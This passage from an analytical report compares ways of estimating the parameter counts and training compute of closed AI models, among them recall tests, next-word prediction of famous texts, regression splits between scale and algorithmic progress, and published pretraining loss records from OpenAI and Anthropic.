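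### Recall per parameter over time

A recall test calibrated on older models would overestimate the size of newer ones if developers had learned to pack more facts into each parameter. One reason to expect this was the "densing law" that another group proposed, under which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months.

Li tested whether the law holds for facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it did, recall scores at a fixed model size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there is no clear improvement. By contrast, scores at a fixed size on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the recall analysis with several other sets of models and scoring rules, and the trend always stayed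 within 0.4 points a month of zero.

They object to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because the law was never meant to cover rare facts. The narrower finding is still useful. Newer models have shown no visible advantage over older ones of the same size on obscure facts, whereas a high score on science questions is weak evidence of size.

At the upper end of the interval, though, two years of progress would add about 8 points, enough to make a new model look more than three times its true size. The trend is also an average over open-weight developers, so a closed developer could have found a better way to teach models facts without affecting it.

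### Predicting the next word of famous texts

Nikolić's method, published in May 2026, uses passages from 37 texts rather than obscure questions. Almost every developer's training data should contain these texts, which include *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. The tester shows the model a fragment of 4 to 24 words and asks for the next word. Larger models have memorised more of these texts, so they are right more often.

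For each text, Nikolić took 100 random fragments at each of six lengths and tested each fragment with five differently worded prompts. A prediction counted as correct if any of the five prompts produced the right word. Four obscure recent texts served as a baseline for how well the model guesses words in general. The full procedure takes 123,000 prompts per model and gives 444 accuracy figures.

A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then reduces these to one number, z, by finding the weighted sum that best separates the models. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters:

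size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62 × z)

A model with a z of 3 would have about 265 billion parameters. The fit has an R² of 0.95, and when Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

A second test compares the unknown model with each of the dense models, text by text. If the unknown model outscores a dense model across the 37 texts more consistently than chance would explain, the tester concludes that the unknown model is larger. Among the dense models, about 90 percent of such conclusions were right. Nikolić's final lower bound is either half the estimate from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the unknown model beat, whichever is greater.

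The method gives only a lower bound because the closed models may be mixtures of experts, which recall famous texts less well than dense models of the same total size. Nikolić tested the method on 16 open-weight mixtures of experts, and none of the bounds exceeded the model's true size. The bounds ranged from 86 percent of the true size for WizardLM-2 8x22B to 11 percent for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters and a bound of 111 billion. Because this percentage varies so much between models, no fixed correction can turn a bound into an estimate.

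The bounds are likely but not certain to hold for closed models. They held in all 16 trials, but that is compatible with a failure rate as high as 17 percent. The curve gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion, and the bound held only because Nikolić halves the estimate.

### Where the two methods disagree

The table sets the methods side by side, using results without extended reasoning. The first five models are open-weight mixtures of experts.

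| Model | True total size | Li's estimate | Nikolić's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1.3 trillion | 444 billion | 222 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 333 billion | 118 billion | 111 billion |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 300 billion | 73 billion | 89 billion | 44 billion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 35 billion | 37 billion | 35 billion |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 80 billion | 106 billion | 51 billion | 35 billion |
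| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 2.2 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 1.1 trillion | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | 1.3 trillion | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | undisclosed | 49 billion | 572 billion | 405 billion |

For the open-weight models in the table, the two estimates differ by a factor of three at most. They are also fairly close for Claude Opus 4.6, but differ 18-fold for GPT-4.1. The estimates can be close and still be wrong, since both methods put Llama 4 Scout at about a third of its true size.

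Refusals easily explain why Li's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is lower than Nikolić's. The model declined about 85 percent of Li's tier 5 questions, while Nikolić's test gives a model little opportunity to refuse. The top of Li's 90 percent range, about 160 billion parameters, is well below Nikolić's lower bound of 405 billion, and the bound is more believable in this case.

The gap between the two estimates for GPT-4.1 is harder to explain. Judging by the effect of the penalty, the model's tendency to guess accounts for less than a factor of two. Its design could account for more, because Li's calibration includes mixtures of experts while Nikolić's doesn't, and Nikolić's estimate for MiMo-V2-Pro was too low by a factor of five. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4.1 on data unusually rich in rare facts, which would inflate Li's estimate, or trained it not to reproduce books word for word,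 which would lower Nikolić's. No public evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

If GPT-4.1 has several hundred billion parameters, both methods' estimates are far off, but no further off than some of their estimates for open-weight models. If Nikolić's estimate were five times too low, the model would have about 610 billion parameters, just below the 677 billion at the bottom of Li's range. The two methods' estimates are closer together for the older GPT-4o. Its score on Li's test implies about 390 billion parameters, and Nikolić's estimate is 139 billion. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion, inferred from price and speed, falls between them.

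Nikolić interprets the identical bounds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 as a sign that OpenAI had stopped adding parameters. The bounds are weak evidence for this because all three come from the same comparison. Each model beat Cohere's Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters, but not the next larger model. The estimates from the curve, between 122 and 163 billion, support the claim somewhat better, but mixture-of-experts models with the same estimate can differ several-fold in total size.

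The two sets of estimates also rank different companies' models differently. Li's estimates imply that GPT-4.1 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's imply that it is about a seventh of the size. The methods agree much better on relative sizes within one family of models released together. Li's scores imply that GPT-4.1 is about four times as large as GPT-4.1 mini, and Nikolić's estimates imply about six times. The two models probably had similar training data, and both almost always guess when they lack an answer, so much of the error cancels out. The combined range for GPT-4.1's absolute size is still wide, from Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion parameters to Li's upper bound of 6.9 trillion.

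## Dividing the gain between scale and better methods

To estimate how much of the rise in capability came from scaling, researchers usually use regression, which fits one equation to data from many models. This requires a capability score, a training compute figure and a release date for each model. Because developers of closed models don't disclose training compute, researchers have to rely on rough outside estimates or leave out most of the strongest models.

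### The regression and its slope

The standard equation is

capability = k × ln(F) + q

F is the training compute, k is the slope, and q is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Nobody can measure q directly, so researchers treat it as the capability that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the growth in an economy's output that inputs such as labour and capital don't explain. Both measures also include any errors made elsewhere in the calculation.

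If q rises by Δq in a year, models trained with the same compute become Δq units more capable, or a developer can reach the old capability with e^(Δq/k) times less compute. This reduction is larger when the slope is shallow, because matching the improvement by scaling alone would then take much more compute.

To find the slope, a researcher needs models that differ only in compute. Meta trained the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, by the same recipe on the same amount of text. The larger model took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times as much compute as the smaller, so the difference in their scores measures the effect of scale.

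Ho and colleagues applied this to their capability index, which links benchmarks through models tested on several of them. They had enough data to estimate a slope for three model families, all from Meta. They used each slope to calculate q for the most capable models of their time and measured how fast q rose. They left out distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output.

| Source of the slope | Slope k | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
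|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |

The equation uses natural logarithms, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.39 units, and the central result is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Treating the slope of 0.168 as the gain per tenfold increase would wrongly give 59.

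Ho and colleagues also found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. If better methods accounted for 0.297 units of that, scaling accounted for about 0.25, or slightly less than half. This split is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which implies much faster progress than earlier research, but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they included distilled models, which allowed them to add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the central estimate fell only to 5-fold.

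A percentage split between compute and better methods can look far more exact than the estimate behind it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how long professionals took to complete tasks with help from different models, and attributed 56 percent of the time saved to compute and 44 percent to better methods. But the split relies on an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute reduced task time by 6 percent, and chance alone would produce an effect that large about three times in ten.

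### How much of the frontier's gain came from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gave compute a much larger share. They collected scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. They fitted all the models together:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(F) + period + developer + model

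Here y is the score corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of y, which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The period term covers methods that all developers shared by a certain date, the developer term covers one company's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains. This equation uses base-10 logarithms, so its slope can't be compared directly with the slopes in the table.

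Shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. But the whole gain had already appeared by the middle period, so the data don't show steady progress.

Developers also differed greatly in efficiency at any one time. The regression implies that a small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. An equation that gives every developer the same q on the same date is therefore a crude approximation.

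At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, with GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. In this calculation, scaling compute contributed 2.9, more than the entire gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and company advantages 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3, apparently because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than is typical for an OpenAI model.

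The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, describes the level of a model's performance, not the gain. The share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both figures with a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but starting at 10²¹ FLOP would lower them to about 62 and 84 percent.

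The result for the gain depends heavily on GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues took estimates of parameters and training data for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.AI, and used 10^27.6 (4 × 10²⁷) FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is about 15 times the middle estimate based on its hardware and seven times the highest. The result also depends on the regression's slope, which fell from 0.789 to 0.467 when they fitted only the 61 largest models from major developers. The table shows the contribution of compute to the gain of 2.5, recalculated with the rest of the regression unchanged.

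| GPT-4.5's training compute | Slope from all models | Slope from large models of major developers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.9 (114%) | 1.7 (68%) |
| 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.0 (77%) | 1.2 (46%) |

Compute is a major cause in every cell, but its share ranges from a little under half of the gain to all of it. The lower slope isn't clearly the better estimate, because errors in the estimated compute of large closed models may have flattened it.

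Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models, and scaling still contributed most at the frontier. This supports the result for better-documented models, but it can't test the conclusion about GPT-4.5, which was one of the 16 removed. They also left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for inference compute. With these included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. This probably explains part of the difference from Ho and colleagues, whose frontier includes reasoning models.

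Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. A study of the most capable models and a study of the models that reach a given score with the least compute can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data about whether scale or methods contributed more.

### Methods that pay off more at larger scale

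Both regressions assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without various innovations. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced in language models.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target for pretraining loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gave a factor of about 77.

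Most later innovations, by contrast, had little effect on the slope of the Transformer's scaling curve, which hardly changed when Gundlach and colleagues removed four post-2017 improvements, including the newer way of encoding word positions. Multiplying the separate savings from the innovations they tested predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the innovations together delivered a 7.9-fold gain.

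The other innovation that helped more at scale was a change in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, most of any extra compute should go to a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results for small runs, but following the older one wastes more compute as runs get larger.

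Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, the new balance of parameters and data 3.7, and everything else about 2.6, for a combined factor of 3,360. The Transformer and the new balance, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of that total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only about 20.

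The gain from such innovations doesn't divide neatly into a part due to scale and a part due to methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute rose tenfold. The new methods therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3 at the 2026 scale, but they would have reduced it by a factor of only 2.5 at the 2025 budget.

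Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. If the company scales up first and then changes its methods, scaling adds 4.8 points and methods add 5.2. If it changes its methods first, methods add 4 points and scaling adds 6. Both calculations are correct, because some of the gain required both changes. A researcher can report a definite figure for scaling only by stating which methods were in use when the compute increased.

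The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year. The advantage over a dense Transformer stays at a factor of two, so its growth rate is zero. The comparison with the LSTM therefore shows rapid progress even if no new methods are invented.

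The size of these effects is much less certain than their existence. The Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figures therefore extrapolate the LSTM curve across about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25 percent, the scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain. But the researchers did not test improvements in data, which may be even more important.

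Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training combinations of public model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. At the largest budget, better data made compute 12 times as effective, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as effective. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the estimates from frontier models, but the runs were small and included no post-training. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found a similarly modest gain of 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

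Methods might keep improving even if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to keep scaling. If their compute were fixed, they might look for methods that get more from small runs, as some university researchers already do.

### What an error in compute costs

When a developer withholds a model's training compute, an outsider can use the regression to express the resulting error in years of progress. If the compute estimate is wrong by a factor of r, the error is

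error in years = k × ln(r) / Δq

With the central estimates from Ho and colleagues, k is 0.168 and Δq is 0.297 a year. The table applies the formula to the three factors that Epoch AI uses for its confidence classes.

| Error in compute | Capability wrongly assigned | Years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.18 units | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 0.39 units | 1.3 |
| 31-fold | 0.58 units | 1.9 |

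If the estimate is too high, some of the gain from better methods is attributed to scaling, and if it is too low, the reverse happens. A 31-fold error would misassign 0.58 units, about the whole gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The conversion to years is also uncertain, because a tenfold error equals 0.7 years with the Llama 3.1 figures and 1.8 years with the Llama 2 figures.

For example, Ho and colleagues give GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 capabilities of 1.60 and 2.09, a gap of 0.49. Under the usual compute estimate for GPT-4 and the middle one for GPT-4.5, compute rose 13-fold, which accounts for 0.43 of the gap, or 88 percent. The share falls to 61 percent at the low end of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 and rises to 114 percent at the high end, which would mean OpenAI's methods had got worse.

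These figures treat GPT-4's compute as known. If GPT-4 used three times the usual estimate, the share for scaling drops from 88 to 50 percent. The share is also specific to these two models. At the average rate, better methods would have added nearly 0.6 units between their releases, but in the middle estimate they added only 0.06. One likely reason is that GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so it lacks an important improvement of that period.

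An estimate for the whole frontier can tolerate larger errors in the estimates for individual models, as long as those errors are independent. Averaging over 16 models then cuts the typical error to a quarter of what it is for one. But if outsiders leave the same thing, such as reinforcement learning, out of every recent estimate, averaging doesn't reduce the resulting error.

### Four faults and what would cure them

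The most basic problem is that newer models also tend to use more compute. Ho and colleagues show how much this matters by estimating the slope in three ways. Using the slope from model families, they found that the compute needed fell 6-fold per year. When they estimated the slope from all the models regardless of date, it rose to 0.22, because models with more compute also tended to have better methods, and the estimated yearly fall was only 2.7-fold. When they fitted compute and date together, the estimated fall was 20-fold.

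Data from more frontier models would not separate the effects of scale and methods if those models also combined newer methods with more compute. Small new models help because they combine recent methods with little compute. Better experimental design helps most, such as training models with old and new methods at several sizes. A closed developer could publish such results without disclosing the size of its products.

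Even comparing models within a family doesn't solve a related problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies choose how much compute or data to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods might scale up because it expects a good return, or hold back because it is already ahead of its competitors. Either choice makes compute depend on the quality of the company's methods, which the researcher can't observe.

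Whitfill simulated this with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent when companies with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 percent when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). In one earlier study, the observed effect of more data was about a ninth of the effect in controlled experiments, which could mean that the study overstated progress ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two effects could differ for other reasons.

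A larger sample would only make the biased estimate more precise. Correcting the bias requires experiments or an event that changed a company's compute but not its methods, perhaps a late delivery of chips. Estimating the slope from model families avoids part of the bias, but the researcher still needs to know how typical frontier companies are of the rest.

Even a large sample of past data can't reliably predict future gains if the pace of improvement changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that pretraining began to improve much faster in early 2026, so a constant yearly gain fitted to data up to 2025 may no longer hold.

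Errors in compute cause a different fault, because random errors flatten the slope. In a simple regression,

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true compute figures and E is the variance of the errors, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the models' compute has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and each estimate has a 90 percent interval of a factor of ten in either direction. V is then 1 and E is 0.37, so the measured slope is 73 percent of the true one.

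This flattening of the slope is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose that each year frontier capability rises by 0.55 units and compute grows 4.5-fold, and that the true slope is 0.168. Better methods then reduce the compute needed for a given capability about 6-fold a year. With the flattened slope of 0.123, the estimate becomes about 19-fold. The bias is usually worse when the regression also includes release date, because much of the real variation in compute follows the date and only the rest helps to determine the slope.

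Adding more models with equally poor compute estimates does not remove the bias. A researcher can correct for it if the size of the errors is known, or avoid it by taking the slope from open-weight families, as Ho and colleagues did. But placing each closed model on the line still requires an estimate of its compute, and only disclosure can remove the error in that estimate.

Leaving closed models out of the data is also a problem, because the frontier is then measured without many of the models that define it. Filling the gaps with estimates brings back the errors in those estimates, and estimates derived from benchmark scores are circular. Collecting more open-weight models can't solve this, since their developers may use different methods and may have distilled them from closed models. Researchers should at least report results with and without the estimated figures, as Mertens and colleagues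 do, but they need the developers' own figures to include closed models properly.

The last fault is that training compute leaves out much of what now makes models better. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more pretraining. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, that gain equals 0.39 units, or 1.3 years of progress. The regression would attribute all of it to better methods, although some of it came from using more compute on each answer.

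Distillation distorts the figures in a similar way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from and used 3 percent as much training compute, not counting the original's. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and found that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Its estimate includes post-training. Picking the most efficient model at each date is reasonable for studying how quickly others can catch up, but it is weak evidence of what scaling contributed at the frontier.

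Testers can often hold inference compute fixed themselves. To account for post-training, they would need the developer to disclose how much compute each stage used and whether larger models supplied the training data, or to provide scores from before and after post-training. Anson Ho's best guess, which tries to allow for all training compute, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is an informed judgment, not the output of a regression.

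### Scaling laws that need no compute figure

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a closed model's benchmark scores in place of its training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) developed this approach from 77 open-weight models in 21 families. It used principal component analysis to reduce the models' scores on eight benchmarks to a few measures of capability. The first measure accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent.

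Within each model family, capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). The slope and position of the line varied because some families turned compute into capability more efficiently than others. But the relationship between a model's capability and its results on harder tasks was the same across families, so a researcher can predict those results without knowing the model's compute.

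To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of 30 larger models much more accurately than they could from training compute. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent. In May 2024 they registered predictions for models that did not yet exist, and by September they had checked these predictions against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise reports that observational laws predict better than laws based on compute or parameters.

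The method can also express a closed model's capability as an amount of compute. The researcher chooses a reference family and asks how much compute that family would need to match the model:

equivalent compute = e^((capability − q₀) / k₀)

Here k₀ is the slope for the reference family and q₀ is the quality of its methods. Ruan and colleagues used Llama 2 as the reference, so the result is in Llama 2-equivalent FLOP.

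The same method can be applied to the index from Ho and colleagues, on which GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. This gap is equivalent to 190 times as much compute with Llama 2's slope of 0.20, or about 6,300 times as much with Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the largest models in either family, and the choice of reference family changes the result by a factor of about 33.

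Like Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores, equivalent compute combines the effects of scale and better methods. Suppose OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5 took five times as much training compute as GPT-4. Measured logarithmically, the extra compute would account for 31 percent of the gap in equivalent compute between the two models with Llama 2 as the reference, and 18 percent with Llama 3.1. Without OpenAI's figure, a researcher could still use equivalent compute to predict what GPT-5 can do, but could not calculate either percentage.

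## Checking outside estimates against published training loss

Outsiders still lack the compute figures they would need to work out how much of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from scaling. But OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic did the same on December 4. Outsiders can use these figures to check some of their earlier estimates and to see how much capability rose while pretraining did not improve, though they can't tell from loss how much compute a developer used or how many parameters a model has.

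### How pretraining loss is computed

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The tester does the same for the other words, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

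| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 5% | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 40% | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 2% | 3.91 |

The average, 2.61, is the loss. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 4 percent, its loss would be 2.38. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.61 gives a perplexity of about 14, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely words.

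In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the measure is central to understanding progress because training a predictor is equivalent to training a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it. A word that the model gives a probability of 2 percent takes about 5.6 bits, and one it gives 4 percent takes about 4.6.

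The test is fair only if the text was not in the model's training data. OpenAI uses code from its internal codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, quotes them calling that code "a very good held out" because they know it isn't public.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's record covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of code. The table gives six of the loss values, which 机器之心 reported. The last column shows the probability that would produce each loss if the model assigned that same probability to every token in the sample.

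| Model | Date | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the record, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would take more than five years at the old pace and about nine months at the new one.

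The ratio is less certain than the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. The old slope is close to zero, so a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the old slope were 0.035 instead of 0.022, the same fall in 2026 would be only 4.5 times as fast as the old trend.

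Loss that falls faster over time is surprising. Under the scaling law L = E + k / C^α, if a company's compute grows by the same factor every year, its models' loss should fall more and more slowly as it approaches E, the part that no amount of compute removes. The fall can speed up only if compute grows faster than before or something besides compute changes.

### How earlier claims held up

Outsiders had made several claims about OpenAI's pretraining before anyone could check them. The table scores four of them against the record.

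| Claim | Main evidence at the time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not successfully scaled up pretraining after GPT-4o | Industry reporting | Mostly right until late 2025, but GPT-4.5 is an exception |
| GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o | Price and hardware | Supported, though loss doesn't measure size |
| GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's changing use of compute | Weakly supported |
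| GPT-5.5 was a scale-up | Recall tests | Right that pretraining had improved, but the size is unconfirmed |

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a page of LessWrong posts, gw calls it basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and links to a newsletter from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. This is largely consistent with the published record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

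GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, so OpenAI did complete a stronger pretraining run, and the claim is wrong if it means that every attempt failed. But OpenAI's next models returned to roughly the earlier level, which supports the claim if it means only that OpenAI had no scaled-up model that it kept building on. Roughly constant loss across a company's listed models also doesn't show whether the company tried to scale up and failed or preferred smaller models, because failed runs rarely appear in lists of models.

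The lower loss would be expected if GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o, as its price and the hardware evidence had suggested. According to the notes on the GPT-4.5 talk, OpenAI treated each whole number in the GPT series as a 100-fold step. If the steps are even on a logarithmic scale, the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is tenfold, close to the 13-fold increase that the middle hardware estimate implies. This evidence does not establish the number of parameters, since OpenAI could also have lowered the loss with more or better text.

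GPT-5.2's training loss partly supports Epoch AI's conclusion that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and still had a worse loss than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's methods are unlikely to have got worse, so the most natural explanation is a smaller pretraining run. But the published losses cover only pretraining, and Epoch AI's claim was about all of GPT-5's training.

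Recall tests gave the least certain result. Li's current estimates are 1.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.4 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, which looks like a large increase. GPT-5.5's loss was well below GPT-5.2's, but Mowshowitz dates the improvement from GPT-5.3, two releases before GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's loss was also only about equal to GPT-4.5's. If GPT-5.5 were larger than GPT-4.5 and had benefited from 14 months of better methods, its loss should have been clearly lower. This is weak evidence that 4.7 trillion is too high, provided that GPT-4.5 had about 3 trillion parameters, as inferred from its price.

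### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's record goes back to Claude 1. The table gives its loss values, along with any AECI scores that 机器之心 reports. The AECI is Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
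| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
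| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, but METR is more cautious. Techkoll reports that METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The yearly rate of loss reduction changes less when only released models are counted, and the size of the change depends on the date used for Claude Fable 5.2. From Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.013. That is 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 dates from September, as 机器之心 reports, or 0.022 a year if it dates from November, when Epoch AI tested it as a new release. If the November internal model replaces Fable 5.2, the later rate is 0.043 a year,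 about twice the earlier one. Some of that increase is due to dating, because an internal model enters the record sooner after training than a public one does.

### Why loss and capability come apart

The record is most useful for separating what happened in pretraining from what happened afterwards. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the AECI. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The three Sonnet models in Anthropic's table have identical losses to three decimal places, but their scores differ by more than ten points.

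Pretraining loss in practice measures effective compute, because more compute and better methods both lower it. GPT-4o and o3 therefore had about the same effective compute, so nearly all of the 22-point gap between them must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

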